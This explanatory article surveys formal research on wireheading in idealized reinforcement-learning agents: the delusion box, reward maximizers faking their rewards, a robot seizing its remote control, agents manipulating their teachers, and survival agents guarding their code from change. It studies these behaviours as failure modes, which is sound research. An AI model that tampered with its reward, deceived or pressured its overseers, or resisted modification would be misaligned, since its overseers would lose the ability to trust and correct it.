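# Formal analyses of wireheading and self-delusion in reinforcement-learning agents, 2011 to 2015

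## Reward, learning agents and the ideal learner AIXI

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that maximize a numerical reward signal over time. Wireheading, which some writers call reward tampering, means gaining reward by interfering with the machinery that produces and delivers it, instead of doing the task the designer meant to reward. Between 2011 and 2015, a few researchers studied the problem mathematically by working out what would happen if idealized agents with unlimited computing power could tamper with their own rewards or senses. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that most such agents would delude themselves by deliberately altering their own observations to score well. Daniel Dewey wanted to replace agents that maximize reward with agents that learn what to value, and Bill Hibbard proposed computing an agent's goals from its learned model of the world.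 Most of this work builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

### The learning loop

A reinforcement learner works in a cycle. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's history is the record of all actions and observations so far. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains that reward passes only from the environment to the agent because humans will eventually be part of the environment and want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong.

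For example, a cleaning robot in a two-room flat can move to the other room or run its suction at each step. Its observation consists of which room it is in and whether its camera shows dirt. A sensor in the nozzle supplies the reward, which is 1 when dirt passes and 0 otherwise. A short history might be: move, dirt in view, reward 0; suction, floor clear, reward 1; move, floor clear, reward 0. The owner wants clean floors, but the learning algorithm's only measure of success is the reward from the nozzle sensor.

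That number travels along a physical path called the reward channel, which here consists of the sensor, a wire and a cell of memory. A robot that tips out its dustbag and sucks up the same dirt again collects reward that the designer never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, a wide class that includes cases where the channel works perfectly. Wireheading is interference with the channel, as when a robot bridges two contacts so that the sensor reads 1 at every step.

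Two robots with the same reward can arrive at such behavior by very different routes, depending on how they learn. A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of how well each action has paid off in each situation, and has no picture of why. Q-learning, the standard example, stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

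Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero, the first pickup of dirt raises the estimate for running the suction on a dirty floor to 0.1. The second raises it to 0.19, ignoring later rewards. The learner can only discover something new by trying it. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis that implements AIXI and related agents in software, Aslanides (2016) notes that model-free learners still commonly explore by occasionally taking a random action.

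A planning agent uses a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, and it compares courses of action in the model before taking any of them. If the model covers the robot's own wiring, the planner can work out that bridging the contacts would yield a reward of 1 at every step, without ever having touched them. The Q-learner has to discover the contacts by chance, and until then it has no evidence for its estimate of the value of touching them. AIXI is an extreme form of planning agent.

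### The universal agent's decision rule

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a general agent of which AIXI is a special case. A universal agent considers every computable environment consistent with its history and plans optimally against that mixture. Apart from its sets of possible actions and observations, three ingredients fix its behavior:

- A prior $\rho$, which gives each environment program $q$ a weight between 0 and 1 for how plausible it is before any evidence comes in.
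- A utility function $u$, which gives each history $h$ a number between 0 and 1 for how desirable it is.
- A horizon function $w(t,k)$, which sets how much the agent, deciding at time $t$, counts the utility it will have at step $k$.

An environment is a program that takes in actions and outputs observations. A program is consistent with a history if it outputs the history's observations when given the history's actions. Each new observation rules out the programs that would have output something else. The probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ of seeing observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$ is the share of the remaining programs' total weight held by those that output $o$ next.

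With those pieces in place, the rule takes three lines:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

In the first line, the agent chooses the action with the highest value. The second line defines an action's value as an average over the agent's possible next observations, weighted by their probabilities. The third adds the utility of the resulting history to the value of the best action available from there. That action's value is calculated with the second line again, one step further into the future, and the recursion continues until the horizon function ends it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) uses the same recursion with a weight that depends only on how far ahead a step is. A common choice is $\gamma^{k}$ for a step $k$ ahead, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which keeps the total finite.

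Reward enters the rule only through the choice of $u$. For a reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau split each observation into a reward and the remaining information, and define the utility of a history as its latest reward. Their horizon function gives weight 1 to every step up to a fixed distance $m$ ahead and 0 to every step beyond. The agent's final goal is to maximize the sum of the rewards it observes. Other choices of $u$ give agents different goals but the same way of planning, and the proposals of the following years mostly consist of changes to $u$.

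AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with the prior $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the length of the program $q$ in bits. A program's weight equals the chance of producing its bits by tossing a fair coin. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the prior favors simple explanations. Hutter took it from Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction. In Hibbard's version, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

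As a toy example of the rule, suppose the cleaning robot is in room 1 with a broken camera, and only two environment programs are consistent with its history. One is 10 bits long and puts a single patch of dirt in room 2. The other is 12 bits long and puts it in room 1. (Real programs would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one, so the robot gives room 2 a probability of 0.8. If it has two steps left, moving and then running the suction has an expected reward of 0.8. Running the suction in room 1 first has an expected reward of only 0.2, because if it fails, the robot has too little time to move and try again. With three steps left, trying room 1 first has an expected reward of 1, since the robot can still clean room 2 if it picks up nothing, while moving first is still worth only 0.8. The rule includes no separate drive to explore. The agent gathers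 information when it expects doing so to increase its reward within its horizon.

### Why theorists use an agent that nobody can build

No computer can run AIXI, because applying its rule exactly requires identifying every program that reproduces the agent's history. Some candidates run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable rules out any general method for detecting them. One can approach AIXI's values by running more programs for longer, but never with a known margin of error. Hutter constructed a computable relative, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ that take at most time $t$ per cycle. Its computation time grows as $t \cdot 2^{l}$, which for 100-bit programs is about $10^{30}$ times $t$. Hutter thought it could be implemented directly only in toy environments, if at all.

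One argument for still studying AIXI is that it separates how much experience an agent needs from how much computing it needs, which practical systems mix together. Hutter gives the example of a program that decrypts a message by factoring the public key. The program is very short, so AIXI needs little evidence to learn it. It would take an absurdly long time to run, but running time is not a factor in the theory. Hutter also points out that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial but would leave driving a car as a problem, because nobody has defined precisely what driving well consists of. Ring and Orseau explain in a footnote that only incomputable agents can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee helps in discussing the limits of computable agents. AIXI is also useful for studying wireheading. If an agent with perfect prediction and planning still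 does something its designers would hate, the cause can't be a lack of intelligence, which makes the goal the likely cause.

Theory strongly supports AIXI's predictions. Solomonoff showed that for binary sequences from a computable source, the mixture's total expected squared error over all time is less than about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the source, plus a constant. Because this total is finite over infinitely many steps, the errors must approach zero, and Hutter extended this convergence result to the setting with actions. However, accurate predictions do not guarantee good choices. Hutter's counterexample has two possible worlds. In one, a first action of 1 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and a first action of 0 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. Any agent that starts without knowing which world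 it is in must fail completely in one of them.

Hutter nevertheless expected in 2003 that AIXI would be optimal in some weaker sense. Aslanides lists later results that count against this. Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not explore enough to become optimal even in the long run, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that it can perform poorly under some priors. AIXI is therefore ideal only when judged by its own prior, and anyone arguing about what it "would do" has to specify what it already believes.

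Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines with private working memories, which communicate only by writing symbols for each other to read. Ring and Orseau call placing the agent outside its environment a strong and unrealistic assumption. Even with this separation, the environment writes the reward. If the environment contains a nozzle sensor and a wire, the programs in AIXI's mixture that predict best will include both, along with whatever the agent's actions can do to them. AIXI's rule gives a reward the same value whether it comes from a shorted contact or from dirt.

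### Rats, drugs and the worry before 2011

The word wireheading comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the reward center of a rat's brain and let the rat send current through it by pushing a bar. The rats neglected eating to keep the current coming. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, maps the experiment onto reinforcement learning, with the push on the bar as the action and the current as the reward that the action increases. Hibbard adds that the match is exact only for agents that have a reward signal. The rats also had to press the bar before they could learn what it did, as a Q-learner would, but AIXI could in principle infer the effect from other evidence and go straight to the bar.

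By 2003, Hutter had written that a sufficiently intelligent agent rewarded by humans might raise its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening its teachers. Where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback." But Hutter thought it probably would not, because the long-term consequences would be catastrophic, which is also why most people avoid hard drugs. An agent that stops functioning gets no further reward, so tampering that endangers its survival is a poor way to maximize reward.

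Under this reply, AIXI has a reason to avoid tampering that shortens its life, but no reason to avoid tampering that leaves it intact. An agent that could fix its reward at the maximum and keep maintaining itself would do better by its own measure than one that did only one of these. Ring and Orseau also compared their reinforcement-learning agent to a human drug user in 2011, and found that the agent, unlike the drug user, does not lose its ability to reason or to receive information from the world.

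Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed with Hutter about whether AIXI would use the mechanism Hutter had described. According to the encyclopedia of the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued, before Ring and Orseau did, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The revision history by Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013) traces the argument to a January 2005 message on SL4, a mailing list.

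Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper contains no mathematics. According to Hibbard's summary, it argues that AI agents will try to preserve their utility functions and protect them from corruption by other agents. An agent judges possible futures by the goals it has now, and a future in which it pursues different goals will usually score badly on the present ones. *The Wirehead Problem*, an undated web essay, presents goal preservation as the widely accepted cure for wireheading and credits Yudkowsky with pioneering it, but concedes that a proof was still missing. The cure does not obviously help with a reward maximizer, whose goal is the reward signal itself. Such an agent can short the sensor and still keep its goal intact.

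The reward channel can also include people. In 2001 and again in later papers, Hibbard proposed that a superhuman machine's reward should be the long-term life satisfaction of other intelligent minds, which it would learn to recognize in people. He withdrew the idea in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* because the machine would maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He cited Hutter's 2005 book and Dewey's conference paper as statements of the general problem.

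Dewey's paper and Ring and Orseau's both appeared at the fourth conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held in Mountain View, California, from August 3 to 6, 2011. The conference series covers research on machines with broad, human-like competence, a small field that was somewhat separate from mainstream machine learning. Ring worked at IDSIA, the Swiss institute near Lugano where Hutter had written the 2003 account of AIXI, and Orseau worked at AgroParisTech in Paris. Hibbard, of the Space Science and Engineering Center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted a reply to the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* on September 1, 2011.

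In April 2011, before the conference, Welch (2011) complained in an online newsgroup that Dewey had written a whole paper about reinforcement-learning machines without citing any work from that field. The complaint raises the question of how far the conclusions of all these papers, which concern a perfect planner with unlimited computing power, apply to systems that learn from limited experience, by small corrections, and only in the situations their training includes.

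## The delusion box: agents that can rewrite their own inputs

Ring and Orseau generalized the problem of the shorted contact by asking what a universal agent would do if it could alter any of its inputs before receiving them. In their example, designers who want a robot to explore reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and the robot soon discovers that it can do both by turning in circles. Ring and Orseau expected a more intelligent agent to find a more direct shortcut, because anything that acts in the real world has a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors. They modeled that control with the delusion box.

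### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a box that sits between it and the agent. For the cleaning robot, the inner environment is the flat, the dirt and the nozzle sensor. At step $t$ the inner environment produces a true observation $o^e_t$. The box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent chooses the function. Each action is a pair, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box to run and $a^e_t$ is an act on the inner environment, such as moving to the other room. The box initially runs the identity function, which passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment does not receive the program, so nothing in the flat reacts when the robot reprograms its box.

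The robot could write a program that replaces the reward with 1 but leaves the room number and the camera picture unchanged. The robot would then collect full reward and still see the flat as it is. It could also write a program that outputs "room 1, floor clear, reward 1" at every step, whatever state the flat was in, and it would then receive no information about the flat.

The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, and it has to discover the delusion box from experience. $P(DB)$ is the probability it assigns to the environment containing such a box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored and that $P(DB)$ is high enough for their arguments.

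Orseau later described a more concrete case in an abstract for *Dagstuhl Seminar 13321 Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Hutter and Orseau, 2013). If people steer an intelligent robot by sending it rewards and punishments from a remote control, the robot should do everything it can to get the remote. The delusion box models the situation after the robot has the remote.

### Four agents with different goals

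Ring and Orseau consider four agents with access to the delusion box. All four use the universal agent's decision rule and differ only in the utility function $u$ and the horizon function $w$.

- The reinforcement-learning agent is the reward maximizer already described, with its fixed horizon of $m$ steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 at the step where it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. A test $g(o_1, \ldots, o_{|h|})$ decides whether it has succeeded, and the test takes only observations as its input.
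- The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Its prediction is whichever observation $\rho$ makes most probable. It has the same horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent.
- The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all the environment programs still consistent with the history. It cares only about the step exactly $m$ steps ahead. It does well if, by then, its experience has ruled out as many environments as possible.

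(Strictly, $-\rho(h)$ lies between $-1$ and 0, outside the range Ring and Orseau set for utilities. Adding 1 to it would repair this without changing any of the agent's choices.)

### The reward maximizer's threshold

According to Statement 1, the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box to maximize its utility. The argument compares the agent's value per step with and without using the box. Here $P$ stands for $P(DB)$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent would earn without using the box.

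If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step, it earns 1 per step in worlds that have a box. Ring and Orseau count nothing for worlds that don't, so using the box is worth at least $P$. For an agent that leaves the box alone, they count $\bar r$ in worlds with a box and the maximum reward of 1 in worlds without one. That choice is therefore worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The box is certain to be the better choice when

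$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that receives no reward from ordinary work will use the box by the time $P$ passes 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.67 with an average reward of 0.5, and to about 0.91 with 0.9. Only an agent that already receives the full reward at every step has nothing to gain from the box. Designers can raise the threshold by rewarding ordinary work more, but as Hibbard points out in restating the argument, further exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1.

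The formula is a sufficient condition, so the agent may switch at a much lower $P$. Ring and Orseau make the assumption most favorable to working, which is that it would earn a perfect score in any world without a box. Suppose instead that work earns an average reward of $\bar r$ with or without a box, and that trying to use a missing box earns nothing. Work is then worth $\bar r$, trying to use the box is worth $P$, and the agent switches once $P > \bar r$. At an average reward of 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. At an average reward of zero, any nonzero probability that the box exists is enough.

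Even that may overstate the case for working, because each action has two parts, and the robot can send a program to the box and run its suction in the same step. If the program does nothing in a world without a box, the agent loses nothing by trying and should try whenever $P$ is above zero. Physical tampering usually does interrupt work, since a robot that is prying off its own cover is not cleaning floors, so a real case would fall somewhere between these extremes.

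Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box. A Gödel machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. This requirement would not stop the agent, because the box is an improvement by the agent's own measure.

### The goal-seeker and the predictor

Statement 2 extends the claim to the goal-seeking agent. Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that would pass the agent's test, and let $l$ be the number of actions it needs to reach the goal by real work. Each step halves the value of success, so faking the observations is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$. Working is worth at most $2^{-l}$, on the generous assumption that it always succeeds. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

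$$P > 2^{|o^+| - l}$$

Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is to observe a clear floor in room 1 and then a clear floor in room 2. Two fake observations satisfy the test. If the actual cleaning takes eight actions, the threshold is $2^{-6}$, or about 0.016. If it takes three, the threshold is 0.5, and if it takes two, the box offers no advantage. The agent's readiness to cheat in the eight-action case comes mostly from its extreme impatience. If each step of delay reduced the value of success by only 1%, the threshold would be $0.99^6$, or about 0.94. But greater patience would only delay the agent's use of the box, because fake observations of clear floors pass the test just as real ones do.

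Ring and Orseau's argument about the prediction-seeking agent relies on how quickly a universal predictor learns. Each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining weight of environments, so the predictor makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before it has learned an environment $q$ of weight $\rho(q)$. Suppose the true environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, while all environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-50}$. After about 50 mistakes the agent will be fairly sure that there is a box, but it may make some 950 more before it has learned the true environment. It can avoid these by programming the box to output the same picture forever. According to Statement 3, it will do so as soon as more than half of the remaining weight lies on environments with a box.

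The argument for Statement 3 is looser than the other two. Ring and Orseau don't compare the values of the two choices, and the box helps the predictor only if the real world would keep surprising it. In a very simple world that it had already learned, the predictor would predict perfectly without the box.

The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations to delude themselves, which blinds them to the world. The reward maximizer avoids this because it needs to overwrite only one number, its reward. Ring and Orseau thought this blindness made the first two agents more like human drug users than the reward maximizer is.

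### Why the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent is nearly the predictor's opposite, since it learns most when its expectations fail. Suppose eight environments remain possible, each with a box and equal weight. If a room would appear clean in four of them and dirty in the other four, looking into it will rule out half the weight either way. An experiment with a different outcome in each environment would leave only an eighth of the weight. A box program that always outputs "floor clear" produces the same observation in all eight, so it rules out nothing.

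Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 4 generalizes this. Nothing the agent sends to the box can reduce the remaining weight below the combined weight of all environments that have a box, which was $2^{-50}$ in the example above. Investigating the flat can bring the remaining weight down toward that of the true environment, $2^{-1000}$. Since the agent's goal is to make the remaining weight as small as possible, it will not use the box consistently, though it may still use it now and then.

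In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that an agent can easily fake rewards, but it cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment because it already knows whatever it would put there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function resistant to such faking, but he was not certain.

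The knowledge-seeking agent is scored by what it rules out, so it gives no value to jumping into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did. Orseau says that an agent whose goal was to predict every possible future could jump into such a trap, because its predictions would then be perfect.

### How strong the arguments are

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and say that they give proofs where possible. Hibbard agrees that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. However, the later paper *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau's paper for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", as if this were a settled fact.

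The algebra for the reward maximizer is simple and correct, so the only premise open to doubt is that the agent comes to believe in the box. AIXI can stop exploring too soon. If it settles into cleaning floors before it has any evidence of a box, its $P(DB)$ could stay low forever. Statement 1 therefore describes what a reward maximizer does once it understands its situation, but doesn't establish that it will ever understand it.

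Hibbard notes that the arguments work for any prior $\rho$, not just AIXI's preference for short programs. He found that they also hold when the agent replaces its mixture of environments with the single most probable one, written as a program that can include random events. But the value of $P(DB)$ at any moment depends on the prior. An agent that started out nearly certain that no box could exist, or that touching one leads to disaster, would take much longer to be persuaded otherwise and might never run the experiment that could persuade it.

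Statement 4 is narrower than the other three. It concerns an "optimal" knowledge-seeker that plans with full knowledge of the true environment and uses $\rho$ only to score the results. Ring and Orseau say they expect the learning version to behave similarly, but their discussion then treats it as established that the learning version avoids constant use of the box, which they don't prove in the paper.

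In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proved that, for a class of horizon functions, the learning agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning the value it achieves converges to the best achievable value. The best strategy does not rely on the delusion box, so a learner that comes close enough to that strategy can't rely on the box either. The proof covers only deterministic environments and does not limit what the agent might do early on.

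Statement 4 also depends on a condition that Hibbard identifies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015). He explains that the knowledge-seeker may prefer the real world if it can't predict that world and the box can't generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box with access to a coin would give the agent an endless supply of observations it could not predict, and the 2011 agent would count each one as a success.

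A related problem arises for any agent that has to compute in real time. Ring and Orseau's agent can calculate the output of every program it writes, so no output can surprise it. An agent with limited computing power could write a program whose output took too much computation to predict, and then find that output as unpredictable as coin tosses.

### Knowledge as a goal for general AI

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. In their view, the other three agents care only about some inner value and have no inherent interest in the environment. Designers would have to work hard to keep that value tied to the world, especially one as complex as ours. The knowledge-seeking agent is interested in every part of its environment, most of all the complicated inner part, so it behaves as its designers intended.

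Orseau also studied knowledge-seeking agents for reasons that have little to do with delusion. In the 2011 follow-up, he describes the knowledge-seeker as a completely autonomous agent, halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of pure prediction, whose goal is to explore its whole world optimally. In the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), he argues that AIXI is not fully autonomous because a "teacher" has to define its tasks by handing out rewards. One could therefore call AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

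A knowledge-seeker also avoids the standard reinforcement-learning dilemma of how to divide time between exploiting what is already known and exploring in case there is something better. Orseau told MIRI that a knowledge-seeker, unlike a reward maximizer, doesn't have to choose between the two because exploring is already its way of exploiting.

### The detuned television

Orseau acknowledged in the same interview that the 2011 agent works properly only in a deterministic world. In a world with real randomness, it may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever. He added that one could well call this self-delusion.

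Suppose the cleaning robot has two equally probable hypotheses, that the other room is dirty and that it is clean. Both hypotheses agree that a detuned television shows one of 1,024 patterns at random at every step. The robot therefore assigns a probability of 1/2 to whatever it will see in the other room and 1/1024 to whatever it will see on the television. With the 2011 utility function, the expected score is $-1/2$ for looking into the room and $-1/1024$ for watching television, so the robot watches television. It keeps watching because the next pattern is always just as improbable. A variant that uses $-\log_2 \rho(h)$ fails in the same way, since the television gives 10 bits of surprise per step and the room gives a single bit.

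Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trace the failure to two different reasons why an observation can be improbable. The agent's probability for an observation $e$ is an average over environments $\nu$, each with a current weight $w_\nu$:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e)$$

The result can be low because the agent does not know which environment it is in, which it can remedy by learning. It can also be low because every plausible environment is noisy, which leaves nothing to learn. The 2011 agent works in a deterministic world because each $\nu(e)$ there is either 0 or 1, so all of the agent's surprise comes from its own ignorance.

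Orseau repaired the agent together with Tor Lattimore and Hutter. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced surprise with information gain, the amount by which an observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. For a single step the expected gain is

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e) \log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

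Every hypothesis gives each pattern on the television the same probability as the mixture does, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and watching is worth nothing. The true hypothesis gives the observation of the other room a probability of 1, while the mixture gives it 1/2, so looking is worth 1 bit and the robot looks into the room. The same change removes Hibbard's worry about a box with a coin inside, because the agent knows the odds of its own coin and learns nothing from how it lands.

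Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter called the new agent KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence in its formula. They showed that it does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes, which AIXI in general does not. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing information gain and maximizing entropy are equivalent in deterministic environments. The new definition therefore keeps what was right about the entropy-seeking version.

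The entropy-seeking version has another flaw. Some environments in the mixture may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example with two equally probable environments and two actions. One action has a 10% chance of producing an observation, which would reveal the true environment. The other has a 50% chance of producing an observation that is the same in both environments. The entropy formula assigns about 0.432 to the informative action and 0.5 to the uninformative one, so the agent chooses the latter. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem.

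Aslanides, Leike and Hutter also ran small approximations of these agents in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 tiles, averaging over 50 runs. One tile dispensed a reward at random, three times out of four. In one set of runs, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because its random rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn after finding it, so it wandered and explored slightly more of the maze. When the agents did not know the layout either, the information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the others. These runs tested the repair without a delusion box, which other researchers have since built in software.

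In one run illustrated in the paper, the information-seeker found the dispenser early and left it to explore the rest of the maze. It had seen more than 90% of the maze by step 440. This is perfect behavior for an information-seeker, but a cleaning robot built the same way would examine the dirt and have no reason to pick it up unless doing so was informative.

### Hibbard's objection, and knowledge-seeking as a component

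Hibbard objected in 2012 that the knowledge-seeker has a very specialized utility function and horizon. He wanted a way to avoid self-delusion that would work for the many different agents people might want to build, so he proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

By 2015 Hibbard was arguing that knowledge-seeking agents are also prone to unintended instrumental actions, meaning harmful things an agent does because they help it reach its goal. His standard example is a chess machine that takes apart infrastructure, and even human bodies, to build itself more circuits. A machine that wants to learn everything could want the same materials for laboratories and sensors, and its interest in every part of its environment would give it a reason to experiment on the people there. Ring and Orseau show that a knowledge-seeking agent would not deceive itself, but they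 do not argue that it would be safe or useful to anyone else.

In one of his examples, Hibbard suggests $-\rho(h)$ as a temporary training goal. It would make an agent explore until it had an accurate model of its environment and could switch to the goal its designers cared about. This is a smaller role than Ring and Orseau had in mind, but seeking information has practical drawbacks even here. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), methods that maximize information gain have strong theoretical guarantees, but they have to maintain a probability distribution over possible environments, which makes them computationally demanding and hard to scale to visual tasks such as Atari games or robotics.

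*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) identifies a drawback of exploring for information that more computing would not remove. As an agent revisits a situation, the error in its estimate of future reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits, while the information it can still gain about how the environment behaves shrinks in proportion to one over the number of visits. After 100 visits, the error is a tenth of its original size and the information gain is a hundredth. An agent that explores for information therefore loses its incentive to explore while its estimates are still poor. Even with a correction for this, its guaranteed performance on a fixed reward function is no better than that of an agent that explores using simple visit counts.

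Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, combines the two goals. When the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, it explores for a while as a knowledge-seeker. Otherwise it maximizes reward. With a suitable discount on future rewards, BayesExp's value approaches the best achievable value, averaged over time, in every computable environment. That includes environments with a delusion box, where the best achievable value is a constant reward of 1. If ordinary work yields less than that, BayesExp can approach the best value only by using the box almost all the time. Statement 1 assumed that the agent had explored enough to find the box, and in BayesExp the knowledge-seeking component does that exploring.

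## Agents whose own program can be changed

The agents that use the delusion box are immortal, in that the rule for choosing their next action stays the same whatever they do to their observations. Ring and Orseau note that these agents therefore have nothing to lose by using the box. A real robot's program is stored in a memory chip, which is part of the flat just as the dirt is. People can read or overwrite the chip, and so could a robot with good enough hands.

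### The Simpleton Gambit

In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent modify its own code and gave the environment read-only access to that code, so the agent's reward can depend on which program it is running. In their test case, the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent a very high reward, more than it could earn in any other way, for turning itself into a program that can only repeat a default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximizer would accept because no other choice has a higher utility.

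Suppose the cleaning robot plans 100 steps ahead and expects an average reward of 0.5 per step from cleaning, or 50 in total. If the environment gives a reward of 1 per step to any robot running the simpleton program, switching to that program yields 100. The robot will therefore switch, even though it will never choose anything again, because it values its ability to choose only for the rewards it brings.

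LessWrong adds that an agent that accepts by mistake does very badly. If a simpleton gets no reward when the offer is false, the robot should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 50% likely to be real. The threshold is the same for a robot that must stop cleaning to try a delusion box, but a mistake is worse here because a robot that has made itself a simpleton can't go back to what it was doing, whereas one that reaches for a missing box can resume cleaning at the next step.

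Orseau and Ring call such agents mortal, because they can change their own code until it no longer optimizes their utility function.

### The survival agent

In Ring and Orseau's delusion-box paper, the environment can write the agent's code as well as read it. The inner environment stores the code, and an infinitely fast external device runs it. Each action now has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an act on the inner environment, and the code that the agent proposes to run next. The agent then receives an observation, which passes through the box, and the code $c_t$ that it will actually run, which bypasses the box. When the agent evaluates a possible future, it works out what $c_t$ would do there, so it can foresee the effects of becoming less intelligent.

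Ring and Orseau then define a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code $c_0$:

$$u_t = 1 \text{ if } c_t = c_0, \quad u_t = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The survival-seeking agent has the same fixed horizon as the reward maximizer. It benefits from exploring when it can do so safely, because understanding its world helps it avoid danger. Ring and Orseau expect it to leave the delusion box alone, since fake observations contain no information about threats to its code. The exception is a world that overwrites any agent that doesn't use the box.

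According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau's example is a world with two actions. Action 1 is safe, and action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent finds this description probable enough, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 has since become harmless, or even necessary for survival, the agent won't find out. The argument reuses Orseau's 2010 proof that AIXI explores too little, with deletion in place of low reward. A survival agent is especially likely to stop exploring because a safe routine already gives it a utility of 1 at every step, so exploring can only help if the routine might later become dangerous.

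### When a reward maximizer only tries to survive

Statement 6 is the paper's best-known claim about mortality. It holds that the optimal reward maximizer with access to a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for it under these conditions:

- The agent can only ever run its original code or a simpleton program.
- The simpleton always takes the same action, keeps itself as the next program, and sets the delusion box to output 0, so it earns no reward.
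- The agent's observation has room for the inner environment's true output, including the true reward, next to the reward from the box. The agent can therefore fake its reward and still see danger coming.
- The agent does not have to learn, because it already knows the true environment.

The argument itself is short. With its original code, the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. With the simpleton's code, it gets 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. The two agents have the same horizon, so they rank all plans in the same way. (The argument checks the code one step earlier than the survival agent's definition does, which amounts to shortening the horizon by a step.)

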